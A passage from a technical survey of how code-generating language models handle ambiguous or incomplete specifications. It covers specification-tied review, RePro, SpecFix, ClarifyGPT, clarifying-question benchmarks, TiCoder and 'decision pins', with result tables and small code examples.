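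The stopping rule also measures agreement with the specification, and the specification may differ from what the user wants. After the release, Abenhaïm revised one decision about the interface. The change affected only one source file and its tests, but no number of clean rounds could have shown that it was needed.

### What a fixed text changes in a review

*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) provides a comparison that Abenhaïm's case lacks. Ding and Stevens used Claude and OpenAI's o-series models to help rewrite popular Python libraries as 44 single files that depend only on the standard library. Each new version had to give the same outputs as the original library, which served as the oracle.

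Ding and Stevens first had reviewers examine the code without a frozen specification. The reviewers suggested behaviour changes that nobody had asked for, and when the model made them, the code sometimes did better on internal tests while becoming less compatible with the original library. Ding and Stevens call this "review drift". They then required every finding to cite a clause of the specification or a code-quality problem. Reviewers who thought the specification was wrong had to refer the question to the developer.

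| | Free review | Review tied to the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per module | 19 to 34 | 4 to 5 |
| Blocking findings per module | 7 | 0 to 1 |
| Change in compatibility | −5.5 points | 0 points |

The new rule prevented damage, but it didn't make the code more compatible than it had been before the review. The evidence is also thin, since the figures come from trial runs on matched modules and Ding and Stevens don't report how many. Still, the result fits Jin and Chen's finding that models often reject correct code for breaking requirements that the description doesn't contain. A reviewer who has to cite a clause can't easily do that. ABE-Ralph's contracts restrict the agent in a similar way when it reproduces an experiment.

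### How complete do the criteria have to be?

RePro, the paper-to-code system mentioned earlier, shows how much a loop of this kind gains in each round. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *RePro*, tested it on 20 machine-learning papers from PaperBench. This benchmark has a detailed list of requirements for each paper, which its creators wrote together with the paper's authors and which RePro doesn't use. RePro makes its own list:

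1. DeepSeek-V3 reads the paper three times, looking first for the main components, then for settings, and finally for anything else, paragraph by paragraph.
2. It splits the results into single facts and notes where each one applies, such as a particular dataset. It then removes repeated and irrelevant facts. On average, 895 facts become 164 criteria, each of which the code either passes or fails.
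3. Another model, o3-mini-high, writes the program from the lists of components and settings.
4. DeepSeek-V3 checks the program against every criterion. o3-mini-high then plans the corrections for all the failures together and edits the files one by one.

The last step repeats until the program passes every criterion or reaches the limit of four rounds. PaperBench's weighted score and the plain share of its requirements that the code met both rose until the fourth round:

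| Rounds of revision | Weighted score | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.8% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 55.8% | 53.9% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| 4 | 62.6% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

The first two rounds produced 61% of the 9.8-point gain, compared with at least 76% for the first two repairs in Arimbur's experiments with failing tests. The slower progress is plausible because a paper has far more separate details to correct than a short exercise. The final score is slightly inflated because the researchers chose four rounds after seeing the results on the same 20 papers. o3-mini-high both wrote the code and graded it.

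Most of the gain depended on a thorough list. When the researchers left out the paragraph-by-paragraph reading, the final score was 55.9%, only 3.1 points above the unrevised program. When they let one criterion contain several facts, the score was 58.2%. The full list cost an average of $3.95 per paper, about twice as much as the revisions ($1.85).

Even RePro's full list covered only 79% of PaperBench's requirements. Most of the rest depended on figures or on information from outside the paper's text. But the finished programs met only 61% of the requirements, so at least 18% were on the list and still unmet. In those cases the model had the necessary information and either missed the fault or failed to fix it.

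One program failed for a different reason. RePro's criterion was to "load frozen pretrained features", which the program did by calling `model.feature_extractor()`, but PaperBench required `model.fc()`. The researchers consider the program's version correct in meaning, and the criterion doesn't specify which call to use. RePro's loop therefore mainly helps with stated requirements that the first draft missed.

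### Repairing the description

SpecFix revises the description before anyone uses it to write the final code. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation*, based the tool on the idea that a model can't easily predict how a change of wording will affect the programs it writes. SpecFix therefore generates the programs and compares them:

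1. Extract the worked examples from the description.
2. Generate 20 programs from the description and run them on inputs that the model has written. Put programs with identical outputs in the same group.
3. Stop if there is only one group and it passes all the examples.
4. Otherwise, select the largest group that passes all the examples and reject the others. If no group passes, have the model repair a program from the largest group until it does. The repaired program is then the selected one, and the original is rejected.
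5. Show the model the description with the selected and rejected programs and their outputs. Ask it to reword the description briefly so that only the selected behaviour fits.
6. Generate 20 programs from the new wording, and keep it if they agree more and pass more of the examples. Repeat a few times if necessary.

SpecFix measures disagreement by entropy. If the groups contain shares *p*₁, *p*₂, … of the programs, the entropy is

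SE = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

The first measure is zero when all the programs behave alike. The second, example consistency, is the average share of the examples that the programs pass.

One HumanEval task is to swap the case of all letters in a message and replace each vowel with the letter two places later. In an example in the description, "test" becomes "TGST". Of 20 programs by DeepSeek-V3, 18 didn't swap the case of the vowels and would produce "TgST", and the other two were correct. The entropy of this split is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47, and the example consistency is 0.1. SpecFix selected the smaller group because it passed the examples, and split the instruction into two sentences, the second beginning with "Additionally". All the programs DeepSeek-V3 wrote from the new description were correct.

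An example can also correct a model that always chooses the same wrong reading. In another task, the program must remove from a list any connections that "repeat". All 20 programs kept one copy of each, but the example required removing every copy. SpecFix repaired a program to fit the example and then reworded the description to match. (Taken literally, the published rule for step 6 would reject this repair, because the entropy was already zero and couldn't fall.) Without an example, SpecFix would have found no disagreement among the 20 programs and left the description unchanged, so semantic collapse limits which ambiguities it can find.

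Jia and colleagues tested SpecFix with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on LiveCodeBench and on versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests. The 43.58% mentioned earlier is the share of descriptions that SpecFix modified. It probably overstates how many were ambiguous, because programs can also disagree, or fail an example, because of ordinary bugs. SpecFix modified 17% to 40% of the descriptions on HumanEval and MBPP, depending on the model, but 66% to 82% on LiveCodeBench, where the problems are detailed but hard. The 43.58% is an average of twelve percentages, one for each combination of model and benchmark. If every description counts equally, the share is about 39%.

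On the modified descriptions, pass@1 rose by 30.9% in relative terms, or about 11 percentage points. Jia and colleagues report a gain of 4.09 points across all descriptions, although their results for the twelve combinations average about 3.7. In an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, they measured the effects of 1,167 modifications with three of the models on two of the benchmarks. Pass@1 rose after 32% of the modifications, fell after 11% and stayed the same after the rest.

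The examples seem to matter more than agreement between programs. Average pass@1 was 2.2 points lower when SpecFix ignored example consistency, and 0.9 points lower when it ignored entropy. (These figures come from the results by model. The paper's text swaps them.) This fits the argument about information, because the examples come from the person who wrote the task, while agreement only reflects the reading the model is most likely to produce. Asking a model to find the ambiguity and adopt the most likely reading didn't help. GPT-4o rewrote 62.8% of the HumanEval descriptions this way, and its pass@1 fell from 82.0% to 80.1%.

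Jia and colleagues didn't test the simpler alternative of generating 20 programs and keeping one that passes the examples, which might capture much of the gain without rewriting the description. But other models can also use a repaired description. Descriptions repaired by one model raised other models' pass@1 by an average of 10.48% in relative terms. However, GPT-4o-mini's versions of the MBPP tasks lowered pass@1 for all three other models, by 3 to 6 points. A model that rewrites a description can put its own misreading into the text, and other models will then follow it.

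### Who settles the choices when a model writes the specification?

Suppose a model expands the example PRD into a full specification and settles an open choice by adding the sentence "Draw one projection matrix before the first run." Once the developer freezes the text, the loop would treat drawing a new matrix for every run as an error and revise the program, even if the PRD's author wanted a new matrix each time.

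Writing the choice down helps because the author can find and change a sentence more easily than notice that a line of code is outside a loop. But somebody has to read the specification closely enough to notice the choice. In Abenhaïm's procedure, the agent wrote a specification that reached 55 pages, and the person in charge only skimmed it. Abenhaïm's original request had settled many visible details, such as when a stop button should appear, but the agent made most of the technical choices.

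A frozen specification can also leave choices open. Ding and Stevens ran their modules against human-written tests that the models hadn't seen. The YAML module, which has a tightly specified interface, passed all 67. A module for retrying failed operations passed 7 of 36, and one for locking files passed none of 13, because their specifications allowed different names and ways of calling the functions. For 33 of 40 modules, the tests relied on names that the specification had never fixed. Each program was valid by its own specification, so reviewers checking it against that text had no grounds to object. In the runs that compared the two kinds of review, reviewers raised no concerns about the specifications.

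In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) has the model list the ambiguities in a specification and a person resolve each one before the model writes the code. Farchi tried this with ChatGPT in early 2026 on a small banking program that moves money between accounts, and also proved that a transfer never changes the total amount of money.

The model still lost a requirement when it translated the specification into Z, a formal notation. In the original text, the paying account had to belong to the user named as the payer. The translation left this out, so it would have allowed a transfer from somebody else's account. The proof didn't reveal the omission, because the total stays the same whoever pays. Farchi found it by reading the translation. When Farchi let the model choose the program's interfaces, the model left out the starting conditions.

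One gap survived both the reading and the proof. The specification doesn't require the two accounts in a transfer to be different, and the proof treats them as if they always were. Two natural programs then behave differently when someone transfers an amount `f` from an account to itself:

```python
# Version 1: the balance stays the same if a == b
balance[a] -= f
balance[b] += f

# Version 2: the balance grows by f if a == b
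new_a, new_b = balance[a] - f, balance[b] + f
balance[a], balance[b] = new_a, new_b
```

Farchi's program also compares the total before and after every transfer at runtime. That check would catch the second version the first time such a transfer occurred, but it would accept both a program that carries out the pointless transfer and one that refuses it.

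## How much do questions and user feedback add?

Asking the user whether an account can transfer money to itself would close the last gap in Farchi's banking program. A loop that asks such questions avoids the limit on loops that work from the text alone, but the model has to find the right questions and the user has to know the answers.

### How ClarifyGPT decides when and what to ask

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, describe a tool that asks questions only when a model's own programs disagree:

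1. The model writes test inputs for the request, including unusual ones. The tool makes many more by small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
2. The model writes several programs, and the tool runs them all on these inputs.
3. If every program gives the same outputs, the tool treats the request as clear and returns one of them.
4. Otherwise, it groups the programs by their outputs and shows the model one from each group. The model works out what in the request could explain the differences and writes questions about it.
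5. The tool adds the questions and the user's answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

Suppose a user asks a model to "sort a list of elements". If some of the programs it generates sort in ascending order and others in descending order, their outputs differ on almost any list, and the model can ask which order the user wants.

Mu and colleagues tried the tool with GPT-4 on 427 MBPP exercises. It flagged 140 of them and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people, including researchers, students and professional developers, answered the questions. Pass@1 rose from 71.0% to 80.8%, a gain of about 42 exercises. GPT-Engineer, which asks questions about every request, reached 73.8%.

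The participants hadn't written the exercises, so each questionnaire included the unit tests with their expected outputs. Mu and colleagues used the same tests for scoring. The participants were in effect passing information from the tests to the model, so the trial doesn't show how well people answer from their own intentions. But pass@1 rose from 51.5% to 60.2% on a version of the exercises with about 100 tests each, which suggests that the answers conveyed general rules as well as the expected outputs of a few examples.

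### A dialogue that ends in agreement

ClarifyGPT can't ask about a choice that the model makes the same way every time. Richter and Papadakis, who measured how often models do this, also ran ClarifyGPT's procedure on their altered tasks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the programs, and a language model that knew the intended behaviour answered the questions as the user. The questions continued until all the sampled programs behaved alike.

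| Altered tasks | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1 on original tasks | Consistently wrong before | After one question | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 23.0% | 37.3% | 48.7% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 32.3% | 42.1% | 48.7% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% | 49.7% | 76.5% | 86.2% |
| HumanEval | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 17.1% |
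| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% | 31.9% | 48.4% | 73.6% |

On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the dialogue raised pass@1 by 14.9 points, 10.4 of which came from the first question. Pass@1 was still 24.5 points lower than on the original tasks.

On the ambiguous tasks, the share of consistently wrong answers more than doubled, from 23.0% to 48.7%, even though total failures fell from 63.6% to 48.7%. The dialogue stops only when the programs agree, so in every row the final pass rate and the final share of consistently wrong answers add up to 100%. At the start, every program was wrong in the same way on 23.0% of the tasks, and the other 40.6 points of failures came from tasks on which the programs disagreed. On balance, the dialogue turned about 15 of those 40.6 points into passes and about 26 into consistent failures.

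However, the dialogue removes a warning sign for the user. Before it, the programs disagreed with each other in almost two-thirds of the failures. Afterwards they disagreed in none, so the user could no longer rely on disagreement to spot a wrong program.

Richter and Papadakis give two reasons why so many failures remained. The model never asked about the 23.0% of tasks where all its programs were wrong from the start. When it did ask, it could only ask about differences between the programs it had written. For example, if two wrong programs differ in how they treat an empty list, the model asks about empty lists, and the answer doesn't correct the main misreading.

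### Does skill at coding bring skill at asking?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models' questions more directly in *ClarifyCodeBench*. They deleted information from 419 LiveCodeBench problems, leaving one to three gaps in each, and wrote a question and answer for every gap. For example, one problem asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. At each turn, a model could ask one question or write the program. If GPT-4o judged that the question matched one they had written, the model received the answer. Otherwise, it was told that the point wasn't ambiguous.

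Closing all the gaps took an average of 1.65 questions per problem. In this July 2026 study, most models asked fewer:

| Model | Questions per problem | Asking score | Pass@1 after asking | Pass@1 with the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 41.1% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
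| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 27.2% | 35.0% |

The asking score rewards models for asking the right questions early. If the *i*-th question closes a new gap, the model earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, which is 1 for the first question, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. The score is the total divided by the most the model could have earned with the number of questions it asked. This favors models that stop early. A model that asks about one of a problem's two gaps and then writes the program gets a perfect score of 1.

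Models that were better at coding weren't consistently better at asking questions. Across the seven rows, the correlation between the asking score and pass@1 with the full text is about −0.2, which is no evidence of a relationship with so few results. Reasoning improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs when the text was complete, but it didn't improve the model's questions. On problems with two gaps, even the best model asked about both only 8% of the time.

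The gap of 8 to 20 points between the last two columns remains even after the model has been allowed to ask questions. Fang and colleagues attribute it to missing information, but their examples suggest that it includes other faults. In one, the program must process up to 100 instructions on a stack of 100 cards. The deleted sentence, which stated that the stack never runs out, follows from those numbers. The model's faulty program starts with an empty stack, so it misses a requirement that was still in the text.

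Models can learn to ask clarifying questions more often. In *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025), a model trained on examples of unclear requests asked questions in 63.6% of its responses. The share of good questions was 51.9%, more than double the share for models without this training.

### Checking that an answer would matter

A model could also compare possible answers before it asks. In *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model lists many candidate questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards those that are irrelevant or that the text already answers. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second. The tool runs all six programs on the same set of at least seven inputs. For each input, it accepts a group's output if at least two of the group's three programs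 agree on it. It keeps the question only if the two groups have different accepted outputs on some input.

This is a search for a separating input between two readings that the model has spelled out. It can therefore find a choice that ClarifyGPT would miss because the model always settles it the same way. In October 2026, Fang and colleagues compared the methods on ClarifyCodeBench, with a limit of five questions per problem. With GPT-5.5, the results were:

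| Method | Questions that matched a gap | Gaps found | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 59.3% | 15.1% | 62.5% |
| Separate agent decides when to ask | 34.3% | 20.3% | 63.7% |
| ClarifyGPT | 20.0% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| CONTRA | 50.2% | 36.7% | 64.6% |

CONTRA found more than twice as many gaps as the model did on its own, but pass@1 rose by only 2.1 points, which could be chance. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gain was 1.2 points, and ClarifyGPT lowered pass@1 by 2.8 points. One possible reason is that contest problems repeat much of their information, as Akli and colleagues found, so a model can often fill a gap without asking. The model may also have seen the original problems in training.

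Neither method would work well on the example PRD if the programs set no random seed, because programs that follow the same reading would print different average accuracies. ClarifyGPT would report a disagreement whether or not the PRD was clear. Three programs that assume the same answer would rarely print the same average twice, so CONTRA would accept no output and discard the question about redrawing the projection. A usable check would have to compare the runs' starting matrices instead.

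### Questions about existing software

An agent working on existing software can find some missing details in the code. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, mainly by removing code and error messages. A second copy of GPT-4o simulated the user, answering questions only from the full issue and the names of the files that needed changing.

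The researchers first tested whether agents could tell that an issue was incomplete. They gave each agent either a full or a shortened issue and recorded whether it asked a question within the first three turns. Some instructions only said the agent could ask, while others stressed that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Asked about shortened issues, neutral instructions | Asked about full issues, neutral instructions | Asked about shortened issues, strong instructions | Asked about full issues, strong instructions |
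|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the two Sonnet models became good at telling the shortened issues from the full ones, and only with encouragement. Even their results may overstate this ability, because the shortened issues look very different from the full ones and an agent could do well by asking whenever an issue is brief. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally vague issues contain more technical detail than the shortened ones, which may make the gaps harder to notice.

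In a second experiment, the instructions required every agent to ask questions. All six models then solved significantly more of the shortened issues than they did without asking. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of its rate on the full issues, and Llama 3.1's was only 54%.

The better agents also asked different questions. The Sonnet models read the code first and then asked about four questions, mostly about behaviour that the code couldn't reveal. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, many of which the code could have answered. Even after learning which files to change, it often searched for them again.

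Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, gave the decision to ask to a separate agent, which watches the coding agent's work for signs that information is missing. They also used less detailed versions of SWE-bench Verified issues. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this pair of agents solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could ask. A later version of *Ask or Assume?* added open models. The blog article *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) gives the other results:

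| Tasks solved | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened issue, no questions | 54.8% | |
| Shortened issue, one agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Shortened issue, separate agent decides when to ask | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full issue | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With Claude, the separate agent almost closed the gap. The article's percentages imply that the pair asked questions on 344 of the 500 tasks and solved 227 of those, while the version that couldn't ask solved 153 of the same tasks. On the other 156, the pair solved 120 and the version that couldn't ask solved 121, so the agent seems to have skipped questions mostly on tasks that didn't need them.

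The same design helped much less on the contest problems in ClarifyCodeBench, where with GPT-5.5 it found 20.3% of the gaps. A coding agent that explores a large project leaves a record of failed searches and false starts that a second agent can read for signs of missing information, but work on a short contest problem leaves little of this record.

### New software for a client

Someone who builds a program from scratch has less code to consult. In SWE-Clar, which Li and colleagues based on freelance jobs, the agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client who has the full requirements. For two of the nine models, Li and colleagues varied how much the agent could learn and when. Each figure is the share of the 100 tasks on which the finished software passed every acceptance test:

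| What the agent could learn | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the client | 6% | 5% |
| Answers to questions, before coding only | 49% | 39% |
| Answers to questions at any time | 26% | 13% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

These are the largest gains from asking in any of the experiments, but they reflect more than learning how the client wants the software to behave. The tests have to start each program and read its output, and the agent can get some of the details this requires, such as input and output formats, only from the client. An agent that can't ask may write software the client would accept and still fail because the tests can't run it. Ding and Stevens' rewritten modules failed outside tests for the same reason.

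Asking questions didn't recover every missing requirement either. Li and colleagues set no limit on the number of questions, but the nine models typically stopped when the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request. Some of the rest were probably easy to infer, since the models' programs met 78% to 89% of individual requirements. Even with full requirements, 25% to 29% of tasks failed, and questions about what the client wants can't prevent those failures.

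The third row is surprising, because an agent that can ask at any time can still ask everything at the start. Li and colleagues suggest that agents confuse their early assumptions with the answers that later replaced them. Agents may also put off questions and then never ask them. At the end, the agents that could ask throughout gave worse answers about the client's requirements, which fits both explanations.

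In Edwards and Schuster's experiment, by contrast, the successful pair asked 43% of its questions in the middle of the work. In an existing project, an agent may have to explore the code before it knows what is missing. For new software, the evidence favours asking first, although it comes from only two models.

### Feedback on a first version

People also discover preferences by looking at a result. But a user who only tries the program may never come across the choices that matter. Cuadron and Gupta also found that a complaint alone often isn't enough for a repair.

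Fang and colleagues built a version of CONTRA that addresses both problems. It is a plugin for Claude Code that lists the agent's choices after the code is finished. One part extracts the choices the agent reports. Another compares the request with the changed code, without access to the agent's report. For some choices, the plugin also writes an alternative version of the code and a test that only the current version passes.

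In a demonstration, a user asked the agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. The agent's code signalled to websites that it accepted every format another library could read, including zstd, although the request had mentioned only Brotli. The agent's final message didn't explain this choice, but the plugin listed it with a test, so the user could keep the behaviour or ask for a change. The whole process cost $0.70 and took a little over two minutes.

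Fang and colleagues also ran the plugin on 40 small changes to Python libraries. It listed 262 decisions, 116 of which appeared only in the independent comparison. This result is more encouraging than Mitsui's, where a model reviewing finished programs rarely named the open choice. But the lists averaged between six and seven decisions for a change to a single function, including additions nobody asked for and work the agent postponed. Fang and colleagues didn't test whether users read such lists or whether the final code came closer to what they wanted.

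### What a question costs

Each question interrupts the user. In Mu and colleagues' trial, people answered about 400 questions to get 42 more correct programs, or roughly 10 questions per additional program. Edwards and Schuster's pair of agents asked about 1,050 questions to solve 73 more tasks, or about 14 per additional task. The pair asked 3.6 times as many questions with Kimi K2.6 as with Claude but solved the same share of tasks.

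Results on ClarifyCodeBench show a trade-off between avoiding unnecessary questions and finding the gaps in a requirement. With GPT-5.5, ClarifyGPT asked five questions for each one that matched a gap, compared with two for CONTRA and 1.7 when the model decided for itself. The model that asked the fewest unnecessary questions missed 85% of the gaps. Some of the unmatched questions may have been reasonable, because the benchmark's list of gaps covers only the information that annotators deleted.

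Whether a question is worth asking depends on the choice. If a model's guess is wrong with probability *p*, a wrong guess costs *L* and a question costs *c*, a question with a reliable answer pays off when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

To use invented figures, suppose the user who wrote the example PRD takes two minutes to answer a question. If the model guesses wrongly about the projection 30% of the time, and each wrong guess means repeating five hours of training, guessing wastes 90 minutes on average, so the model should ask. If it guesses the number of decimals wrongly 10% of the time, and each mistake takes five minutes to correct, guessing wastes 30 seconds on average, so the model should choose without asking. None of the methods described here estimates *L*. CONTRA can show that two answers lead to different outputs, but not how much the difference matters to the user.

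### Simulated and real users

In most of these experiments, a language model played the user. Simulated users are patient, always available and unlikely to change their minds. They also have information that real users may lack. Richter and Papadakis' simulated user knew the intended program, and the one in Ambig-SWE knew which files to change, though people who report bugs often don't. Ambig-SWE acknowledges that its simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one.

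Only Mu and colleagues directly compared answers from people with answers from a simulated user. On the same MBPP exercises, GPT-4 scored 80.8% with people and 78.7% with the simulated user, so the simulation didn't exaggerate the benefit. However, both kinds of user could see the tests, and the comparison doesn't show how much people's answers would help without them.

Simulated users can also be less helpful than real ones. In ClarifyCodeBench, if a model asks a sensible question that isn't on the list, the simulated user replies only that nothing is ambiguous. A real user would probably answer the question and might add other useful information.

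Simulated users make mistakes too. In SWE-Clar, a supervising model checked 4,418 of the simulated client's replies before the agent saw them, and sent back 561. About 300 of those were wrong (7% of the replies checked). About 60 were still wrong after revision, and real clients have no supervisor to check their replies.

With an error rate of this size, asking helps more when users are divided than when nearly all of them want the same thing. In the earlier example with two readings, a loop that always follows the more popular one is right for 70% of users. If it asks instead, and users answer wrongly 7% of the time, it is right for 93%. But if 95% of users want the same option, asking and following every answer is slightly less accurate than always choosing that option.

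Real users also don't always have an answer ready. In the conversations behind SWE-Clar, clients revealed most of the requirements missing from their first request early, but an average of 31% came after the first quarter of the recorded exchange. The simulated client, by contrast, had the full list from the start. If the model asks whether each run needs its own projection, the user who wrote the example PRD might reply "whatever is normal", which leaves the choice to the model again. To get a more useful answer, the model would have to explain how the choice affects what the average means.

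## Can the open choices be listed and settled before the code is written?

People who can't answer an abstract question about a program may still recognise the right result when they see it. TiCoder, a Microsoft Research tool, relies on this. It shows the user a single test, such as whether a function should return true for "aa_bb_cc", and asks whether the test is right. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, tried it with Codex, an early OpenAI coding model:

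1. The model writes 100 programs and 50 tests from the request.
2. TiCoder runs the programs on the tests' inputs and adds further tests based on the outputs.
3. It shows the user the test that splits the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail.
4. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined". TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer and chooses another test.

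If *a* programs pass a test and *b* fail it, the test's score is min(*a*, *b*)/max(*a*, *b*). A test that 50 of 100 programs pass scores 1 and removes half of the 100 whether the user says yes or no. A test that 90 programs pass scores 0.11 and removes only ten if the user says yes.

With TiCoder, pass@1 on MBPP rose from 48.2% to 70.7% after one answer and to 85.9% after five. The task's reference program supplied the answers in place of a user. When TiCoder chose tests at random, the scores were only 63.2% and 71.9%, so the choice of test matters. The 48.2% baseline exaggerates the gain, because Codex already scored 61.6% when it wrote only its most likely program.

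Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, asked 15 programmers to find the one correct program among five. The programmers succeeded 40% of the time without help and 84% after approving or rejecting two tests, and they reported less mental effort with the tests. When they had to supply the expected outputs themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than without help.

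One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from zero. Everyone who was shown the result 0 for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 approved it, but half of those who had to supply the result wrote 3. A wrong answer like 3 makes TiCoder discard every correct program. The participants worked from written descriptions, so the study measured how well people judge results rather than how well they know their own intentions.

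Concrete results can also expose gaps that people miss when they read rules. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a formal specification for finding the elements that two arrays share. It required every returned element to be in both arrays and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it strong, but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Anyone shown an empty result for the arrays [1, 2] and [2, 3] would probably object.

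Like ClarifyGPT, TiCoder depends on disagreement between sampled programs, so it misses any choice that the model always settles the same way.

### Decision pins

Mitsui's decision pins avoid this problem by starting from a named choice and making two programs disagree about it on purpose:

1. A model reads the requirement and lists the points it leaves open.
2. For each point, the model writes two throwaway programs that settle it differently, and suggests an input that should show the difference.
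3. The procedure runs both programs on the input. If the results agree, the model has to try again.
4. A person sees the input with the two results and picks one.
5. The pin records the open point, the input and the chosen result. It goes into the prompt for the real program and later serves as a test of that program.

For the sphere-volume task described earlier, the throwaway programs could be:

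```python
def volume_a(r):
    if r < 0:
        raise ValueError("negative radius")
    return 4 / 3 * math.pi * r**3

def volume_b(r):
    return 4 / 3 * math.pi * r**3
```

Running both with a radius of −2 confirms that they differ. If the person prefers the error to a negative volume, the pin is:

```text
Open choice:  what to do with a negative radius
Input:        volume_sphere(-2)
Result:       raises an error
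```

Step 3 is needed because models often identify a real open choice and then suggest an input that doesn't reveal it. One of Mitsui's examples is a function that finds the smallest number in a list. The requirement doesn't specify whether the function may reorder the list. A model suggested the list 3, 1, 2, but the function returns 1 either way. The difference only shows up if the test checks the list after the function runs.

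### A pin for the example PRD

The example PRD doesn't say whether training may change the random projection *R*. A pin can settle this by comparing the matrix before and after one training step:

```python
def projection_unchanged():
    run = start_run(seed=0)
    before = run.R.copy()
    run.train_one_step()
    return np.array_equal(run.R, before)

# frozen projection:  True
# trained projection: False
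```

If the PRD's author chooses `True`, the prompt gains the line "Whether training changes the projection: `projection_unchanged()` must return `True`", and the tests gain `assert projection_unchanged()`. The author doesn't need to know how software libraries freeze a matrix.

Running both throwaway programs could also reveal a flaw in this pin. If the weights after *R* all start at zero, no correction reaches *R* in the first step, so even a trained projection stays the same. Both programs would return `True`, so the model would have to choose a different input, such as a run with small random starting weights.

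The pin settles only one of the PRD's open choices. A program could pass it and still use the same frozen projection in all ten runs, so the author would need another pin to settle whether the projection changes between runs. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of gaps in descriptions of research ideas, includes a similar choice between fixing one order throughout training and drawing a new one in each round.

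### How well pins work

Mitsui evaluated the procedure on the 40 tasks described earlier, using each task's two reference programs. The table shows how many of the tasks passed each stage:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model found an input that separates the reference programs | 37 | 37 |
| The pin kept such an input, and it still works when all errors count as the same result | 35 | 36 |
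| The input separates them because of the intended choice | 34 | 36 |

The models therefore produced usable pins for 85% and 90% of the tasks. The throwaway programs helped one model much more, accounting for six of the 37 tasks in the top row, compared with only one for the other model.

To test the pins as checks, Mitsui used 703 programs that the models had written without seeing any pin. A pin and a separate benchmark input each classified the programs by the option they took, and the two methods agreed on 96% of the programs for Claude Sonnet 5 and 97% for GPT-5.5. All 24 disagreements came from three tasks, and either method could be wrong. In one task, some programs crashed by accident on a negative number, and the pin counted this as a deliberate error. In another, a reference program had an unrelated bug, so the pin rejected ten correct programs. A person who picks a result without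 checking it could likewise store a bug as a decision.

The models also followed pins given as instructions. Mitsui tested this on the tasks where a model's usual choice differed from the stored one, ten for Claude Sonnet 5 and eleven for GPT-5.5. All 210 programs gave the pinned result, including the half written with eleven unrelated rules in the prompt. But the prompt had already shown the models the answer for the input being tested.

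On new inputs, which are a fairer test, pins worked in all 19 combinations of task and model. So did a rule that stated exactly when it applied, while a general rule in ordinary language worked in 18. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that a pin instructs a model better than a carefully written sentence. The advantage of a pin is that it can also be used to test the program.

Models follow examples alone less reliably. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave five open models short requests that allowed two rules, along with three example tests that fitted only one. For example, removing duplicates from [3, 1, 3, 2] could give [3, 1, 2] or [1, 2, 3]. The models followed both rules, each when the tests called for it, in only 11% to 66% of cases. When the prompt stated the rule in words, the two best models followed it every time. Mitsui's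 models may have done better partly because a pin also names the choice in words, though they were probably also stronger.

### Rules with unclear scope

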